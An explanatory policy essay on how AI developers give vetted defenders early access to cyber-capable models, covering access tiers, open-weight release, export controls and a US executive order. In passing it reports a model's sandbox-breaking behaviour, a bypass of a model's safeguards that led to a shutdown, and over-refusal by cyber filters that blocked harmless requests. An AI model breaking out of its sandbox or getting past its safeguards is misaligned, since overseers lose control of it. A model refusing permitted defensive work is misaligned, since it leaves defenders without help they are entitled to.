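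Annual losses are a better way than attack counts to compare small and large firms, because losses are harder to overlook, while a firm that starts monitoring its systems will report more attacks. If small firms' losses fell relative to large firms' while attacks kept getting cheaper, defence would be reaching small firms. Insurers could check this because they know how many firms of each size they cover and what each claim cost, but they would have to allow for the many small firms without cyber insurance.

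## Should defenders get the strongest models first?

A software maker that fixes a flaw before attackers know about it protects every customer who installs the fix, including small firms that cannot afford to look for flaws themselves. This is the main argument for staged access, which means giving vetted defenders a capable model before, or instead of, the general public. By December 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were doing this, and the US government had asked to receive new models before other defenders.

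### How developers decide who is a defender

The simplest arrangement is to give a closed group access. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose companies whose software much of the world depends on and gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview. A small group is easy to supervise, but it excludes almost all defenders.

OpenAI began by giving access to individuals. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) explains that OpenAI checks who is asking because a defender and an attacker may send the same request. Individuals could prove their identity through an automated check, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April OpenAI added tiers, with more permissive models for people who passed stricter checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's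 release to about 40 organisations.

OpenAI later made the scheme part of a larger programme, Daybreak, and in August split access into two tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Daybreak Blue as the tier for defensive work and Daybreak Red as the one that also covers offensive tasks, such as authorised attacks on a company's own systems. The rules that OpenAI had in force on 30 November show how much depends on the tier:

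| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Usual refusals | Usual refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is vague and probably favours large firms. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users must also accept monitoring and sign a binding agreement, and since September they have needed a hardware security key, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. These requirements make it easier to trace anyone who misuses the model, though they don't prove good intentions.

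Developers can also release a model to everyone and refuse cyber requests. Anthropic did this in November with Fable 5.2, which shares an underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's filters block a request, such as one to write an exploit, an older model answers instead. The filters have little information about who is asking, so they block a hospital's security staff as readily as a criminal.

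The two companies' approaches have become more alike. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of its own to security professionals (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Those admitted included Interact Software, which makes company intranets and is not a critical infrastructure provider (*Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security*, 2026). Anthropic's business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without verification through the Claude Security scanner, presumably because the scanner limits what they can do with the model. On 1 December Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to approved US public-sector security teams on a government cloud service.

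### What a head start buys

OpenAI argued in February that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, so defenders should benefit from its models first. Glasswing gives this some support, since firms with early access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed.

A more recent example is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to some Red customers on 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, puts the cost of a search of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) at $1.2 million for 948 issues, or about $1,270 each. CyberScoop reported that the model had written exploits for all 948 issues and that their owners had patched the issues, while TechCrunch called them "potential issues", so it is unclear how many were serious. Still, a volunteer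 project could not have paid for such a search, and the fixes are available to every Linux user.

Staged access also keeps a new ability from criminals who have no other way to get it. This matters more the further ahead the restricted model is. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. The models may have seen some of these flaws in training. A security firm that Anthropic did not name reported that one in six of the bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model it tested. At least one other model found each of the rest, so attackers who get past that model's safeguards could find them too.

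A head start doesn't leave a program free of bugs. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said that each round of searching Firefox with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. He is not a disinterested source, since Anthropic published his comment with the launch, but his comment implies that every new model gives defenders more bugs to fix.

### More members, more leaks

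A restricted model becomes harder to protect as more people use it. Suppose each member organisation has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider use its access. With 50 members, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. With 200 members, about the size of Glasswing after June, it is 87%. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Widening access to make it fairer therefore raises the risk that an outsider gets in, unless the checks on each member improve.

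A stolen account does much less damage than a stolen model, because the developer can close the account. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. If someone copied the model, OpenAI could no longer control who uses it. Restricting access can also stop working when another company releases a comparable model, and open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up.

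### Who gets left out

Under these schemes, private companies decide whose software is safer. Mosk compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control because it divides a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, though no government imposed it. The companies' choices also affect competition. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were Glasswing launch partners and can build OpenAI's cyber models into those products. Small customers may benefit from buying them, but a smaller security company without the models will find it harder to compete.

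Developers may also apply the word "defender" loosely. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* cites a June Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations". If so, the first users included people who carry out cyberattacks for a government, and outsiders had no say in that choice.

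Independent researchers fare worse than companies. They can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Red, so GPT-6.2 Astra refuses the same requests from a verified researcher as from a stranger. TechCrunch reported that some researchers feel at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their concern is reasonable, though they can still use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. OpenAI could narrow the gap by letting individuals with a record of responsibly reporting flaws apply for Red.

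Refusals also affect people inside the schemes. In August, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hugging Face had the same problem in July while investigating a real attack. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are equally robust. If that is right, and users made similar requests to both models, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks prevented no harm.

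### Should developers publish the weights?

Supporters of open-weight release would avoid having to choose which defenders get access. In a joint statement on 24 July 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, companies including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They also argued that a few closed models create single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect.

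A bank that has a model's weights can test the model for faults, retrain it on records of past attacks and run it without sending anything outside the bank. Keeping data in-house matters to India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, which limited its trials of Mythos to small sets of data because the model runs on other companies' servers. No developer or government can switch off a copy that a defender already holds.

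The counterargument is that nobody can take a published model back from a criminal either. A developer can fix the safeguards on a hosted model or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June, but can do neither once it has published the weights.

Small defenders may also struggle to run open-weight models themselves. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips), which few schools or small firms own. Most would rent the model from a cloud company, which could check identities, keep records and limit use. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, made this point in a letter to the US government. It proposed tying safeguards to how people use a model and opposed restricting publication. But states and well-organised criminals can run the model themselves, so controls at the cloud company would miss the attackers who matter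 most.

Both sides have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and were lobbying about Chinese open-weight models that same week.

A release is easier to judge by what attackers already have than by a general rule. If criminals can already download an equally good model, publishing another adds little risk and gives defenders another choice. Publishing weights months ahead of any comparable open model would take away software makers' head start. That is a reason to delay release, but a permanent ban is harder to defend, particularly because Chinese laboratories would keep publishing.

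### Countries on the outside

Since September 2025, Anthropic's bar on China and Russia has also covered firms majority-owned from those countries, wherever they operate. Chinese companies can still defend themselves with Chinese models, but Mosk notes that those models lagged Mythos Preview at finding flaws. The bar also harms their customers abroad. A British family with a Chinese-made router relies on a manufacturer that can't use the best tool to search its code for flaws. One reason for the bar is that China's disclosure rules would send any flaws that Chinese suppliers found with the model to a government ministry.

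US allies learned in June that they could lose access too. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those working in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell users apart by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Reports suggest officials acted because someone had found a way past the safeguards. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners, and on 1 July international users got Fable back with tighter safeguards.

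Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States never cut off its allies' GPS, but the possibility led Europe to build its own system, Galileo. They think few countries can build their own frontier AI. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, use at least two suppliers, and store an open-weight model along with the computers to run it. They estimate that those computers would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The open-weight fallback is uncertain, because in July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. They also concede that a country short of money would almost certainly get more protection per pound from basic security than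 from training a model.

That concession matters because losing one company's models for 19 days is a nuisance for most defenders, though it could be much worse during an attack. A late start may do more harm than an interruption. CERT-In got Mythos around November, about seven months after Glasswing began. By then, open-weight models had had enough time to catch up with Mythos Preview.

### What the US government has done

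President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's directive. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains three measures that bear on staged access:

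- The director of the NSA decides which models have enough cyber skill to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government.
- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm findings and decide what to repair first.
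- CISA helps bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the section on models does not authorise compulsory licensing. But the Commerce Department used a different law to demand licences ten days later, so that clause gave developers little reassurance.

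A clearinghouse could prevent some duplicated work, such as eleven people reporting the same flaw to one project. The order seems to offer less help to rural hospitals, because it provides no new money and only directs officials to check whether existing grants could support developers of AI tools that find flaws.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supports the 30-day review but would make it compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It recommends that Congress require or reward searches for flaws, and pay for repairs in open-source projects, small firms and utilities. It also recommends making federal contractors meet a security baseline for business software within six months of the baseline's publication. The work was funded by Google.org,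 the charitable arm of Google, which sells frontier models. That may have influenced the advice to keep the review short, though the proposed spending would help many organisations besides Google.

Intelligence agencies have sometimes kept zero-days for their own use, and the order doesn't forbid this for zero-days that officials find during the 30 days. Kuntz and Williams's best proposal is to ban it. Their reason is that they expect rivals to find the same flaws within a few months. They write that most assessments suggest China either has comparable models already or will have them in slightly less than a year.

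### When a head start pays

Early access is worth most if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model. If L is the lead in days and R the time defenders need to find, confirm and fix a flaw, customers have L − R days to install the fix. By the earlier formula for the patch gap, with half of the remaining systems patching every h days, the share still exposed when attackers catch up is

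exposed share = 2^(−(L − R)/h)

as long as L is greater than R. Otherwise every system is still exposed. If R is 90 days, the usual disclosure limit, the results are:

| Half of the remaining systems patch every | Four-month lead (120 days) | Seven-month lead (210 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5% | Almost none |
| 30 days | 50% | 6% |

The government's 30 days could use up part of the lead. If rivals develop their models independently, software makers with a four-month lead would have only 90 days left, and no customer would have the fix in time. The delay does less harm if rivals mainly copy released models, because they have to wait too.

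Confirming and fixing many flaws may take much longer than 90 days. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That is more than twice the roughly 48,000 catalogued in 2025, though many of the 129,000 are probably in private code. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the participants had fixed. It expects verification to become the bottleneck and advises organisations to set aside more staff for it.

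Attackers learn from patches, so patches also put people who install them late at greater risk. A school that never updates its server would eventually have been at risk anyway, but it may be attacked sooner because defenders had a head start in finding the flaw.

It therefore makes sense for developers to give the strongest models first to suppliers of browsers, cloud services and other software that updates itself. Staged access does little for factory controllers and old servers unless someone also pays to repair or disconnect them. Developers could also set a date for wider access when they announce each scheme, because once attackers have a comparable model, the restriction mostly holds back defenders who lack access.
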